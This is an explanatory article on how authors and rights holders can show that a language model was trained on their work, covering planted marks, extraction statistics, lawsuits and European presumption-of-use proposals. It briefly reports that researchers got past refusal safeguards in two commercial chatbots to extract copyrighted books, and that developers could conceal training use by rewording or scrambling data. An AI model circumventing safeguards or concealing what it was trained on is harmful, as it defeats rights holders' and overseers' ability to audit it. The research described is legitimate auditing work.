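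Eleven of the 12 combinations of model and collection had p-values of 0.03 or lower, most of them close to zero, and the last had a p-value of 0.05. Dataset inference, which also used word probabilities, gave a p-value below 0.05 in only seven of the 12. TRACE did well even though the researchers fine-tuned with LoRA, the low-compute method that made single documents so hard to detect in the experiments by Ilić and colleagues. In one model, the mark could still be detected after further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples.

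The false alarm check is only partly reassuring. None of the 12 tests on models that had not trained on marked text gave a p-value below 0.1, but six gave 0.98 or higher, whereas an accurate formula would spread such p-values evenly between 0 and 1. The formula probably misjudges how much the scores vary by chance, perhaps because replies repeat the same phrases. All six errors made false alarms less likely, but errors with another key might make them more likely. An owner could avoid the formula by scoring the same replies with 999 other random keys and ranking the real key among the 1,000, which restores the guarantee of the rank test.

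TRACE also requires the owner to let a language model rewrite the material. That may be acceptable for a set of medical questions, but few novelists would agree to it. Lookalike letters don't change the author's words, but they make the text much less useful for legitimate training. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on collections marked this way, the models' answers were usually much worse.

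Weinberg's paper, from June 2026, projects an AUC of 0.892 for canaries such as rare words, invented technical phrases and identifiers in computer code. Weinberg did not train or test any language model. Instead, a simulator drew scores from bell curves, with the gap between trained and untrained models based on earlier studies. Canaries in code came out best, but Weinberg had built the simulator on the assumption that they would be among the easiest to detect. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the projected detection rate ranged from 33 to 78 per cent, depending on the size of the model and the share of marked documents. Weinberg lists tests on real models as the main task for future work.

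### Who can use a mark

A mark covers only copies that the owner releases after adding it. The novelist can't mark books already in circulation, and marking a new edition helps only if a developer collects that edition. The same goes for photographs and forum posts that have been online for years.

Most individuals can't mark even their new work, because marking requires many copies. A news site can add the same hidden string to every article it publishes, and a question-and-answer site can do this even more easily. A patient can't mark her own medical record, but a hospital could add invented records to a collection before sharing it with a software supplier. If the supplier fine-tuned a model on the collection, the marks would make up a much larger share of the training data than they would in data from the open web.

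A negative result is weak evidence that the developer didn't use your data, because data cleaning can remove your marks before training, whether or not the developer intends it to.

### Planted marks in court

Publishers planted marks long before language models existed. Meeus and colleagues mention fictitious streets and towns on maps and made-up entries in dictionaries. If an invented town turns up on a rival's map, the publisher needs no statistics to show that the rival copied it. Courts have often accepted that such a mark shows copying but still ruled against the publisher who planted it.

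The best-known American example is *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). Rural had put fictitious listings in its telephone directory, and four of them appeared in Feist's. The copying was clear, but the Supreme Court ruled for Feist because names and telephone numbers are facts, and an alphabetical list of them isn't original enough for copyright. In *Nester's Map & Guide v. Hagstrom Map* (1992), a federal court in New York held that false facts presented as true ones have no copyright protection either, because otherwise nobody could safely copy the real facts around them.

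Genius, a song lyrics website, used a subtler mark, arranging the straight and curly apostrophes in some lyrics to spell "Red Handed" in Morse code. The same pattern then appeared in lyrics that Google displayed above its search results. The message takes 22 apostrophes, so if each were equally likely to be straight or curly, the pattern would occur by chance in about one in 4 million songs. This was strong evidence that the text came from Genius, but it didn't show who had copied it, and Google said it got its lyrics from licensed suppliers.

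Genius sued Google and one of those suppliers, LyricFind, in 2019. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, so it relied mainly on its website's terms of use. A federal court dismissed the case in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. Both courts found that these claims were in substance copyright claims, which Genius had no right to bring, so neither had to decide what the apostrophes proved.

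Reddit used an entire post as its mark. In October 2025, it sued the AI search company Perplexity and several data-scraping firms, including SerpApi. According to its complaint, Reddit had created a test post that only Google's search crawler could reach, and within hours Perplexity's answers included the post's contents. If that is right, Perplexity was getting Reddit material through Google's search results. The test doesn't show that anyone trained a model on the post, because a search tool can look up a page when a user asks a question.

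The suit relies on a law against bypassing technical barriers that protect copyrighted works. In Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Mike Masnick criticised the suit as a threat to open access to the web. He also objected that Reddit's users, not Reddit, own the copyright in their posts, and that SerpApi took the material from Google. In July 2026 he reported that a judge had dismissed a similar suit by Google against SerpApi but allowed Google to refile it.

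Reddit has done better so far. On 31 July 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan largely refused to dismiss its case, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Its claims against both Perplexity and SerpApi can go ahead, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026). At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, so Reddit may still have to prove what happened with its test post. The case was still under way in November 2026, according to Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit*.

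## Does it settle the matter if a model reproduces your work?

A long word-for-word match is very strong evidence that the model was trained on that passage or a close copy of it. It doesn't show where the copy came from or whether the developer used the rest of the work. A model may also have been trained on the whole work without reproducing any of it.

Extraction means getting a model to output a long passage of its training data word for word or nearly so. This is possible only if the model has memorized the passage, meaning its weights store the passage in some form. Zhang and colleagues reject ordinary membership inference as proof but accept extraction. If a model that never trained on the passage would have almost no chance of producing it, nobody needs to train such a model for comparison. The argument therefore depends on how small that chance is.

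### How unlikely is a match by chance?

Most researchers take a 100-token passage, give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it continues with the other 50, or about 37 words. In the simplest version, the model always picks its most likely next token, so the passage either matches or doesn't. But chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculate how often a model would produce the exact continuation:

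$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Each factor is the probability of the right token when the model chooses among its 40 most likely ones. The researchers count a passage as extracted if $p$ is at least 0.1 per cent, or one attempt in 1,000. Even a model that gave every token a probability of 0.9 would reach only 0.5 per cent, so the threshold is stricter than it may sound. It corresponds to an average loss of about 0.14 per token, compared with 2.1 for the novelist's chapter.

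Suppose a model never trained on her novel but gives the correct next word a probability of one half every time. It would get five words in a row right once in 32 attempts, and 50 words once in about 1.1 quadrillion. Even one half is a high estimate. At a loss of 2.1 per token, with about 67 tokens to 50 words, the chance of getting all 50 words right is about one in $10^{61}$.

These odds apply only to text that is hard to predict. If a model assigns each word of a software licence a probability of 0.98, it will produce 50 words in a row 36 per cent of the time, even if it never trained on that licence.

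Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often a model matches text it has not trained on. They gave OLMo 2 32B the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. When they checked only the next 10 tokens, the model matched 7.54 per cent of the training passages and 1.84 per cent of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary predictability. When they checked 50 tokens, it matched 0.74 per cent of the training passages and only one of the later ones, which turned out to have been in the training data. The difference in date might make one group slightly more predictable, but that could hardly explain exact matches of 50 tokens.

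A model can also reproduce a text because of the prompt rather than its training. A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not it trained on that sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also tried a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence. The method got Llama 2 13B to produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

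Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, makes both criticisms of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reports that fine-tuned models can reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of some books. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* gives the model a detailed plot summary of each excerpt, asks for the full passage 100 times, and counts any match of five words or more. A model could produce many such matches by rearranging words from the summary. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reports that the model reproduced between 20 and 51 per cent of the book, although no output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row. Cooper accepts the longest matches, of up to about 460 words, as genuine extraction. Cooper wrote the note because people involved in current or planned lawsuits wanted to cite the paper.

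### Books in open models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models with published weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They picked half at random and chose the rest, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated what share of the text they could extract.

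Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book. For most of the 200 books, it had memorized less than 2 per cent. The table compares *Harry Potter* with Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*. Developers trained all three models on Books3, which contains both books.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, passages with $p$ of at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
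|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% of the book | 43.3% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

The researchers also gave Llama 3.1 70B the start of the first line of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and had it generate the rest of the book from its own output. They searched for the most likely continuations and supplied a new chapter heading whenever the model stopped. The result was almost identical to the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

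To check for false alarms, they ran the same test on books published in 2025, after Llama was trained. In one of these books, no passage came within a factor of a trillion of the 0.1 per cent threshold, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. They also ran the test on Phi 4, which wasn't trained on whole copyrighted books, using an essay collection by Ta-Nehisi Coates. Phi 4 reproduced text in four places, all famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

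Because of such quotations, researchers usually claim only that a model trained on the passages it reproduces, not on the whole book. A novelist's most quoted paragraph is therefore poor evidence, and she would get better evidence by testing passages that nobody quotes. If the model reproduces many of them from all over the book, quotation is no longer a plausible explanation.

### Books from commercial chatbots

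In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave the models only a short piece of each book's opening, then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These are their results for the first *Harry Potter* book.

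| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of continuing the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 also had safeguards that the researchers had to get past, while the other two complied with a direct request. Most of the experiments on books in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less of the book. The researchers limit their claim that a whole book was in the training data to four cases, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where they recovered at least 94 per cent of the text.

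The control was a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue its opening. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures don't show what a current chatbot would reproduce.

Even 4 per cent of *Harry Potter* is about 3,200 words, far too much to be a coincidence. By contrast, when the researchers tested GPT-4.1 on *A Game of Thrones*, the model wrote scenes with the right characters and events but no passage that met the 100-word standard. This kind of imitation, like a good summary, is not evidence that the model was trained on the book itself.

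### Completing text the model never trained on

A developer may object that models sometimes complete text that was not in their training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights and found about 150,000 sequences of 50 tokens that it could complete from the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained the model again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment with a different model in *Train Once, Answer All*, and the figure was 74.4 per cent.

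These percentages are not false positive rates for ordinary unseen text, because the researchers started with sequences that a model had already completed, which favours text that is widely copied or easy to predict. The test also required the model to produce only 25 tokens, or about 19 words, which is half the usual standard.

Near-copies in the training data explain much of the result. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues searched that data for a random sample of the sequences the model still completed, and found a near-duplicate of every one. When they deleted all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the completion rate fell to about 1 per cent. The remaining completions were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case in which a model had independently composed the same original text.

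They also showed that a developer could hide the use of a text. They fine-tuned models on many scrambled versions of a recent article, for example with half the tokens replaced at random. Some models then completed the original word for word, although no long run of it appeared in the fine-tuning data. But a developer would need the article to make the scrambled versions, so a model's reproducing it would still be a sign that the developer had used it.

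Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that a near-copy should count as training data because the model did train on the content. This is reasonable, but it means extraction, like a membership test, can't show which version of a text the developer used.

The best answer to the objection is a negative control, which means running the same procedure on similar text that the model can't have trained on. If the model completes the novelist's book but not the control, general skill at predicting her kind of prose is an unlikely explanation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues did this with four pairs of books, each made up of an older book from Llama 3.1's training data and one that the same author published after the training cutoff. A novelist who has published a book since the model's cutoff could do the same.

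They removed quotations from the newer books, because one repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". They then found the most predictable 50-token passage in each newer book and used its probability as the threshold for the same author's older book. For the 70-billion-weight model, these thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games*. With only one control book per author, the comparison can't give a false positive rate, so passages just above the threshold are much weaker evidence than those far above it.

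### When the model reproduces nothing

Many memorized passages are too improbable to appear in a model's output. If a passage has a probability of $10^{-21}$, a tester would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. At a thousand attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, the memorized part of *The Da Vinci Code* that a tester could expect to see word for word falls from 68.5 to 12.3 per cent of the book. Someone who can read the model's word probabilities can therefore find much more evidence than someone who sees only its replies.

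Most training text leaves no such evidence. In the Wikipedia test, the model reproduced less than 1 per cent of the passages it had trained on. Suppose the novelist thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model trained on a passage. If she tries that test once and the model doesn't reproduce the passage, she should lower her estimate only to about 49.8 per cent. Testing a whole book gives her more chances, but a model can train on a book and still reproduce almost none of it, as Llama 3.1 70B did with *Sandman Slim*.

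The test can also miss text the model has memorized. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract about 12.5 per cent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token openings, and nearly 80 per cent with 800-token openings. A test that requires an exact match also misses passages that differ by a word or two. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports that allowing small differences raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42 to 2.57 per cent in OLMo 2 32B.

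A model's refusal to reproduce a book is also weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that it may have memorized later chapters too.

### Asking the chatbot

Asking a chatbot whether it trained on your work gives you no evidence either way. It produces its answer by predicting likely words, as it does with any other text, and its weights contain no list of training documents it could check. The introductory guide *Language Models* (2023) notes that companies often treat training data as a trade secret, so the chatbot is also unlikely to have learned the answer from published descriptions of that data. It may say yes because it trained on reviews of your work, or no because its developer trained it to say no.

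Research on models' statements about themselves gives further reason for doubt, although it doesn't directly test questions about training data. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found that the OLMo 2 models' standard denial of having a mind was almost absent from the text used in the main stage of training but common in the example conversations used later to turn them into chatbots. The paper concludes that such a denial is no better evidence than a trained claim to have a mind. A chatbot's denial that it trained on a novel could likewise reflect the example answers its developer chose, even if the novel was in the training data.

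## Does the evidence hold up when the developer disputes it?

A developer could probably discredit a membership test if the claimant had no other evidence. Long passages reproduced by the model are much harder to explain away. But in most of the best-known copyright cases, proof that a work had been used came from the developer's own research papers, download records or admissions. Claimants often can't get such records without suing. The European Parliament and the French Senate have therefore backed rules that would sometimes make the developer prove that it did not use a work.

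### What a court needs from a test

In American federal courts, a judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough to be used as evidence. The Supreme Court's ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) lists factors to consider, including whether the method can be tested, how often it is wrong, whether other experts have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. The novelist's expert would need an error rate they could defend under questioning, and would have to disclose enough for the developer's expert to repeat the test and look for mistakes. Unlike an ordinary membership test, a randomly drawn mark has a known false positive rate.

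Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, argue that a test must also be robust. They describe a dispute between a prosecutor, an accused and a judge. The prosecutor, who would be the claimant in most copyright cases, submits a text, tests the model and says that it trained on the text. The accused is the developer, who prepared the training data and may have reworded it first. The judge can't see the training data and has to decide from the test score $A$ and a fixed cut-off. A test is robust if rewording a text $x$ into $\tilde{x}$, with the same meaning, hardly changes its score:

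$$|A(x) - A(\tilde{x})| < \varepsilon$$

If a score is further than $\varepsilon$ from the cut-off, the verdict is then the same for both versions.

To see whether existing tests meet this condition, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on documents from five sources, including research papers, Wikipedia and forum posts. They fine-tuned other copies on reworded versions of the same documents, then tested all the models with the original wording. Eight of their nine tests query the model. The ninth uses only the words in a document, and its AUC stayed between 0.50 and 0.53, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the other results. The ranges below cover the five sources.

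| | Model trained on the original text | Model trained on reworded text |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, average of eight tests | 0.66–0.69 | 0.56–0.60 |
| AUC, reference ratio | 0.84–0.92 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Members caught at 1% FPR, average of eight tests | 4–6% | 2–3% |
| Members caught at 1% FPR, reference ratio | 12–20% | 3–8% |

When the researchers also removed names, numbers and dates, the average AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.55.

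These differences could decide a civil case. An American claimant usually has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not, so even a fairly weak test can help. Suppose a judge initially thinks there is a one in four chance that the developer used the book, and a test then flags it. If the test catches 6 per cent of members and wrongly flags 1 per cent of non-members, a positive result multiplies the odds by six, from 1:3 to 2:1. That raises the probability to 67 per cent, which is enough to meet the standard. If the developer reworded its data and the test catches only 2 per cent of members, the same result raises the probability to just 40 per cent, and the judge doesn't know which catch rate applies.

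The table describes models fine-tuned with LoRA, the low-compute method that also made single documents hard to detect in earlier experiments. When the researchers updated all the weights instead, the AUC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 even after rewording. Ertan and colleagues reply that a court needs a fixed cut-off, and that rewording shifts the scores enough to make any cut-off unreliable. That is a fair objection to a verdict on one document, but it is less persuasive against a publisher with hundreds of books, since a pooled test can work with a much weaker signal.

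In the experiment, the model did no worse when trained on reworded text than when trained on the original. The researchers asked the models 325 questions and had other language models grade the answers. The average score was 49.5 after training on the original text and 52.8 after training on the reworded text. But the model scored 47.8 before any of this training, so the questions may not have measured much of what the documents could teach.

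A real developer would find it harder to hide a book this way. The developer would have to copy the book before rewording it, and the work would leave files, bills and messages that a court could order the developer to hand over. Outsiders can also interfere with the evidence. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that people who plant text in public sources can make membership tests give wrong answers about models trained on that text.

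In the model of the dispute, the judge never learns what was in the training data, but American courts have often had other ways to find out.

### What proved use in real cases

An American lawsuit includes a stage called discovery, in which each side has to give relevant documents to the other. A claimant needs enough evidence to reach that stage, but doesn't need to prove the whole case first.

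Testing a model may matter little once the documents are available, as in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Associated Press article *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup ruled the following summer that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Ertan and colleagues note that the decision relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of how the model behaved.

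The evidence in *Kadrey v. Meta* began with Meta's own research paper on its first Llama model, which listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, as a source of training data. Because copies of Books3 were in circulation, authors could check whether it contained their books. Richard Kadrey and other authors sued in 2023, and discovery then produced internal Meta messages about downloading books from pirate libraries.

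The authors had good evidence of use and still lost the main argument. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that training on their books was fair use, largely because they had not shown that the models harmed the market for them. He also noted that Llama would not produce more than 50 words of any of their books, even with prompts designed to extract training data, so extraction alone would have given them very little evidence. The ruling left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them through a file-sharing network.

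The picture agency Getty Images had two kinds of evidence that Stability AI had used its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability had trained on pictures from LAION, a public list of image addresses and captions, and some of the generator's pictures carried distorted versions of Getty's watermark. Stability accepted that it had used at least some of Getty's pictures. But in June 2025 Getty dropped the training claim from its London lawsuit because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. The tests in the earlier sections couldn't have helped, because traces of training data in a model don't reveal where it was trained.

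In November 2025, the High Court rejected most of what remained of Getty's case. The court held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures, but found limited trademark infringement in the watermarks. In December, Getty received permission to appeal the copyright ruling.

A week after the High Court's ruling, a regional court in Munich took a different view of what a model contains. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts made the chatbot reproduce much of the lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models store patterns learned from all the training data rather than particular texts, and that users were responsible for the output. The court compared the lyrics with the output and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It held that the model itself contained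 copies of them. The judgment was open to appeal.

Reproduced passages have persuaded a court, for the same reason that researchers accept extraction as proof. The *New York Times* also used them in its December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, attaching 100 examples in which GPT-4 had continued its articles almost word for word. OpenAI responded that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had put parts of the articles in its prompts.

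The number of attempts may affect how much harm a court finds, because ordinary readers don't prompt a chatbot that way. But it does little to explain the matches, because a model that never trained on an article would be very unlikely to produce a long passage from it, even in tens of thousands of attempts. OpenAI's stronger point is that copies of news articles appear on many websites, so a match may not show where OpenAI got the text.

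The newspaper has also used discovery to search OpenAI's training data for its articles, which gives much better evidence than a membership test. OpenAI let lawyers and experts for the news publishers examine the data on computers it controlled. In November 2024, the publishers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the results. OpenAI recovered most of the files but not the folder structure and file names. The publishers said that without these, the results couldn't be used to show where the articles had gone into the models.

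The parties later fought over chatbot conversations, which, unlike the training data, could show how often users received passages from the newspaper. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

A court may decline to answer questions about training if the claimant has no evidence that it took place. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and a Hungarian court referred several questions to the EU's Court of Justice. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court not to admit the questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). He did accept that Gemini had presumably used the articles when it looked up web pages to answer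 users' questions. His advice doesn't bind the Court, which has yet to rule.

### How authors found their books on the Bartz list

After Judge Alsup's ruling, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. Hundreds of thousands of copyright owners could then find out whether they were covered without testing a model. Somers (2025), in *Anthropic Settlement Website Launches Searchable Database of Works, Claims Portal*, reported on 2 October 2025 that authors could search an official list by title, author, publisher or ISBN, the standard number that identifies a book. Penguin Random House's *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* (2026) directed its authors to the same list and said they could also search by ASIN, Amazon's product number.

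The authors alleged that Anthropic downloaded about 7 million books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi, but the list has only 482,460 works. According to the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, many of the files left off the list were duplicates or foreign editions. Others lacked an ISBN or ASIN, or their owners had registered the US copyright too late or not at all.

An author can therefore be missing from the list even though Anthropic downloaded her book. Another author could wrongly conclude that Anthropic downloaded hers because it appears in LibGen. Some authors found their books in *The Atlantic* magazine's LibGen search tool but not on the settlement list. The Authors Guild explains that the magazine's data dates from March 2025, whereas Anthropic downloaded its files in 2021 and 2022. A book could have been added to LibGen in between, and Anthropic may not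 have downloaded everything that was there earlier. Confirming what a developer took from a source requires the developer's own records, because a leaked list shows only what it could have taken.

Even the official list doesn't prove that a particular Claude model trained on a book. The claims that survived Judge Alsup's ruling concerned how Anthropic got its copies, and he found that it had kept pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them. An author doesn't need proof of training to seek compensation for the piracy, but would need other evidence to find out what a model learned from.

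A judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Associated Press, owners had by then claimed about 91 per cent of the books, and the payment was about $3,000 per book. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website later listed the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award, as expected in the week of 23 November. The settlement covers only past conduct and leaves authors free to bring claims about what the models produce.

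The novelist can look up a title in a minute, without any statistics. But the list exists because three authors sued one company and obtained its records, and she can't use it to learn about any other developer.

### Should the developer have to prove it did not use a work?

Normally, a claimant who says a developer used her work has to prove it. Under a rebuttable presumption, once certain conditions are met, the court instead assumes that the developer used the work unless the developer proves otherwise. The two main European proposals set different conditions.

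The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution adopted on 10 March, asks for a presumption that would apply when a company has not fully met its transparency obligations. Under the Parliament's plan, those obligations would include an itemised list of every copyrighted work used, far more than the summary EU law now requires. The presumption would cover works used in training and works a system looks up to answer questions. If the copyright owner won, the company would pay reasonable legal costs.

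The French bill proposed by Senator Laure Darcos has a single article, quoted in Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). Under it, a court in a civil dispute would presume that the company had used a protected work if some clue in the case made this plausible. The clue could come from how the company developed or deployed the system, or from the system's output.

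Neither proposal is law. Lacourt's *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament backed its resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. But the resolution isn't binding, and only the European Commission can propose EU legislation of this kind. In its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission promised to look at ways to strengthen the position of copyright owners and help them get information, but it did not take up the presumption.

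The Commission then opened a consultation on copyright that included AI, with a deadline of 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Hesse reports in *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026) that on 20 November, Germany, France, Poland, Spain and 11 other member states called for a legislative proposal as soon as possible.

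In France, the Senate passed the Darcos bill unanimously in April 2026, but the National Assembly has twice failed to reach it. Burnod (2026) reports in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* that the first time was on 11 June, when the authors' society LaScam blamed the politician Gabriel Attal for an organised "abandonment" of the bill. Burnod also reports that an Assembly committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November. The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but ran out of time.

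The case for a presumption is that the developer has the records. It collected the training data and can search it, while the novelist has to infer what the data contains from weak evidence or hope that the model reproduces her book. Under the ordinary rule, a developer can benefit from keeping poor records, whereas a presumption would put it at a disadvantage for doing so. Under the Parliament's version, a developer could avoid the presumption by publishing what it had used.

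*Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), a Journal du Net opinion piece against the French bill, argues that it is impossible for developers to prove they didn't use particular data, and that the law would multiply lawsuits and put French AI companies at a disadvantage.

The first objection is too strong when the developer has kept its training data. The developer could search the data for passages from the novelist's book, as Banaei and colleagues searched OLMo's training data for their test documents. Finding nothing would be good evidence that the data did not include the book, at least in its original wording. If the search found a few paragraphs in reviews, the developer could show the court where they came from.

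The objection is more convincing from a developer that deleted its data before anyone expected a dispute, or from a company whose product runs on someone else's model. The French text covers providers of AI systems as well as providers of models. A small firm that builds a writing assistant on a rented model may have no access to the training data and would depend on its supplier to rebut the presumption.

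The prediction of more lawsuits is plausible, because claimants could go to court with less evidence. The number would depend on what French judges accepted as a clue. A long reproduced passage would be a strong clue, as would a book's presence in a collection the developer is known to have used. A chatbot's summary of the plot would be much weaker. If judges accepted membership test results, the test's false positive rate would matter again, though a false positive would oblige an innocent developer to search its records and would not by itself make it liable.

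Industry groups also warn that some models might become unavailable in France. But *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) reports that they gave no examples, so it is hard to tell how serious the risk is.

With a presumption of use, the novelist would no longer have to prove that the developer used her book, but she could still lose, because the presumption would not decide whether the use was legal. Meta won on training even though it had clearly used the books. In the EU, a developer could still argue that it had a licence, or that it relied on the text and data mining exception, which allows the copying of lawfully accessible works unless their owners have opted out.

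Both proposals also apply only to works protected by copyright or related rights. A patient who suspects that a software company trained a model on her medical record would not normally hold such a right in it, so neither presumption would help her.

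## How can you tell that an algorithm priced, ranked or targeted you?

You usually can't tell from your own screen, because it shows only one outcome. A group of people can learn more by comparing what their screens show at the same moment. Researchers can use test accounts that differ in one randomly assigned respect to show that this difference changed the outcome. Such experiments seldom reveal why it did, or whether AI was responsible.

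A grocery shopper and her neighbour can check whether an app shows them different prices by opening it together, choosing the same store and looking up the same eggs. If the prices differ, it is harder to find out why. The two shoppers differ in age, income, phone and shopping history, and the app may also have picked the prices at random.

### Changing one thing at random

Suppose researchers suspect that a website shows an advert for high-interest loans to people who have been reading about debt. They create ten identical accounts, pick five at random to visit pages about debt, and leave the other five idle. All ten accounts then load the same news page at the same time. The five that visited the debt pages all get the advert, and none of the others do.

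Under the null hypothesis, the visits had no effect, so the same five accounts would have got the advert whichever ones the researchers had drawn. The result would then be a coincidence in the draw. The number of ways to draw five accounts from ten is

$$\binom{10}{5} = \frac{10!}{5!\,5!} = 252$$

Only one of these draws matches the accounts that got the advert, so the p-value is 1/252, or 0.4 per cent. If four of the five accounts had got the advert, along with one of the idle ones, the evidence would be much weaker, because 26 of the 252 draws would give a split at least that lopsided, for a p-value of about 10 per cent.

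This is a permutation test. Researchers choose a number that measures how far apart the two groups are, recompute it for every possible draw, and report the share of draws in which it is at least as large as the value they observed. The number could be the difference between the groups' average prices or, for a ranked list, the difference in a particular post's average position.

The size of the groups limits how strong the evidence can be.

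| Accounts in each group | Possible draws | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 17% |
| 3 | 20 | 5% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.0005% |

The shopper and her neighbour are in the first row. Even if they could toss a coin to decide whether to swap shopping histories, a single comparison would tell them almost nothing about whether the histories affected the price.

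The test doesn't assume that the accounts are independent of one another. This matters for advertising, where the same advertisers' budgets pay for the adverts shown to all the accounts, so an advert shown to one may be unavailable to the next.

But the researchers have to decide what to look for before they see the results. Suppose the ten accounts received 500 different adverts, each of which appeared in exactly five accounts. Even if the debt pages had no effect, we would expect about two of the 500 to appear in all five debt accounts and nowhere else by chance. Someone who searched the results and reported only those two would be mistaking chance for targeting.

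### Finding the email behind an advert

In that example, the researchers already suspected a particular cause. It is harder to find the cause when there are hundreds of possibilities. In 2014, Google used the contents of emails to choose some of the adverts in Gmail, a practice it said in 2017 it would stop, so any email in a full mailbox might have triggered an advert. *XRay* (Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2014) described one of the first general tools for narrowing down which emails were responsible.

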